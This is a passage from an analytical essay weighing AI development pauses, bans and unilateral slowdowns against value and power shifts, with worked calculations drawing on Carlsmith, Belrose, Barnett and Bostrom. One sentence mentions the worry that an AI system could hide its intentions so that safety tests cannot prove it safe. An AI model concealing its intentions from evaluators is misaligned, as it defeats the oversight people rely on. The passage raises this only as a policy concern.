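The form of a delay determines which danger to values is largest. The table shows the largest fall in v that each delay could offset, given a 20% initial risk of catastrophe and a background risk of 0.1% a year. It uses both the slow rate of safety progress from the earlier examples and the fast rate from Gan's scenario (own calculations).

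| Form of delay | Main danger to values | Loss covered if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | Loss covered if it removes 64% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country slows for six months | Rivals catch up | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Leading countries agree on a two-year pause | The leader gives away its secrets | 4.1% | 17.8% |
| Thirty-year global ban | Enforcement becomes a tyranny | 16.7% | 17.6% |

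The long ban can make up for four times as much value loss as the two-year pause if safety work is slow, but no more than the pause if it is fast. Gan shows why by converting a pause into "effective months". Knowledge gained early in a pause leaves less risk for later months to remove, so at Gan's rate of progress a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 months at the starting rate, and a 24-month pause about 10.1 (own calculations). A pause of any length is worth at most about 11.6. Losses from value change have no such limit, and may speed up as enforcement becomes stricter.

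The fast rate also assumes that researchers can study advanced systems and use them as assistants. A total ban would prevent both, so it may be fairer to compare a thirty-year ban at the slow rate with a two-year pause at the fast rate. The ban then covers 16.7% and the pause 17.8%.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement that could become a long ban. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and would keep today's safe applications available. With slow progress, a thirty-year version would be worthwhile if it had less than about a 24% chance of producing a permanent tyranny worth 0.3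 and did no other damage to values (own calculation).

A short coordinated pause avoids most of the policing, but rival powers have no inspector as neutral as a domestic regulator. Carlsmith notes that a domestic regulator can read a company's secrets and approve its next model without telling competitors. If American and Chinese inspectors must both judge whether the next American system is safe, the United States would expect its algorithms to leak, and its lead would shrink. A two-year pause could reduce risk enough to offset the 8.1% loss from a shift to 70/30 if safety work is fast, but not if it is slow.

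Countries may also have less reason to cheat than people assume. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither does. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth b, and one where neither rushed is worth the average of the two. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.45 × (1 + b), so holding back is better unless b is below about 0.11 (own calculation). A country would therefore break the agreement only if it thought the rival's world almost worthless or didn't believe in the risk. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously, because a government that sees no danger will rush whatever others do.

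A country that slows down alone needs no foreign inspectors, but it risks the 24% loss from a rival catching up. If progress is slow, a six-month pause is a mistake when it has a 5% or greater chance of causing that loss. If progress is fast, the threshold is 37% (own calculations). Belrose adds that the researchers least concerned about safety would move to laboratories elsewhere, that illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and that other governments would try to take the lead while they could. All three would make the arrival of AI more dangerous as well as shift influence. The loss would then come through both p and v, making it larger than the loss from either effect alone.

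### What can be undone

People can end a pause but can't undo the launch of a superintelligence, which favours waiting if they learn something while they wait and act on it. In the example of the well-run and badly run worlds, a delay gains only 0.5% if it must run its full course. If people could recognise the badly run world at once and launch while survival probability was still 0.8 and v was still 1, the expected value would rise to 0.92, a gain of 15% (own calculation).

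Bostrom models how safety testing could inform the decision to launch. Decision-makers in his model don't know how dangerous the first systems are, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. The best plan is to launch early if the systems keep passing and wait if they keep failing, which does better than any date fixed in advance. But such tests usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, though they are better at spotting clearly terrible systems. In the base case, the whole benefit of the delay comes from reducing the risk within that range, so testing would do little to show whether the delay had worked. A worsening in values is probably even harder to measure, because no test gives a pass or fail result for the quality of the far future.

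A pause may also be hard to end. Among the past moratoriums Barnett compares, scientists soon lifted the 1974 one on recombinant DNA, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. Germany's 2011 pause on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

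Belrose expects an AI pause to extend itself, because nobody can prove that a system is safe if the worry is that it hides its intentions, and because a pause becomes more dangerous to end the longer it lasts. Belrose calculates that hardware progress alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers would start using all that computing power right away, and capabilities could jump. Lifting it slowly would help, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage it.

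A 6.4% chance that a delay becomes a permanent ban would cancel the whole gain in the base case if a world without advanced AI were worth nothing on the scale of the far future. If such a world were worth 0.4 on that scale, the chance would have to be about 12% to do so (own calculations). Barnett mentions a permanent ban but doesn't consider it particularly plausible.

Lost influence may be the least reversible effect of a delay. A country can lift its pause quickly, but it can't bring back the researchers who left or make leaked algorithms secret again, and if AI then arrives, the new balance of power may become permanent. Waiting preserves everyone's shared choice about whether to build superintelligence, but the country that waits may lose its ability to decide what the technology is used for.

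Some designs make a delay easier to end. Carlsmith prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a defined way to get approval for the next step, to a single long pause. He also suggests having an agreement's powers expire unless its members renew them, and dividing oversight among several independent bodies. These measures reduce safety somewhat, because a rule that expires automatically can expire too early. In the base case, they would be worthwhile if they halved the value loss, from 5% to 2.5%, and raised the final risk by no more than about 2.3 percentage points (own calculation).

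### When even the direction is unknown

Many people respond to this much uncertainty by leaving value change out. This is partly justified, because any chance that values improve offsets part of the expected loss. Even the 24% loss from a rival catching up becomes an expected loss of 4.8% if there is a 40% chance of a gain of the same size instead. The 5% expected loss in the base case therefore assumes fairly confidently that values will get worse. If the only possible outcomes were a 10% loss and a 10% gain, for example, the loss would need a 75% chance (own calculations).

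A delay could raise AI risk as well as lower it. This uncertainty about direction shrinks the expected safety benefit, just as it shrinks the expected loss from value change, so it would be a mistake to apply it only to values. Belrose shares Barnett's worry that a pause would hold back safety research, and points to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Suppose that a delay either cuts the risk from 20% to 10% or raises it to 25%. If v falls by 5%, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that it cuts the risk is above 61%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it is worthwhile only if v falls by less than 3.0% (own calculations).

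When the starting risk is uncertain, the correct break-even loss comes from averaging the survival probabilities before applying the formula. If the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, and a delay halves it, the correct break-even loss is 15.9%. Calculating the loss separately for each risk gives 2.6% and 33%, which average 18% (own calculations).

Some people would avoid probabilities altogether. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* considers a country that can't estimate the chance that a rival is secretly breaking an agreement. It recommends minimax regret, a rule that picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight.

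The same rule can compare a delay with an immediate launch. Suppose the risk after a delay is between 5% and 18%, and the change in v is between a 15% loss and a 5% gain. Launching at once could forgo up to 0.20 of expected value and delaying up to 0.10, so the rule favours delay. If the worst possible fall in v is 30% instead of 15%, delaying could forgo up to 0.23 and the rule favours launching (own calculations). The result therefore depends on the most extreme loss included, however unlikely it is.
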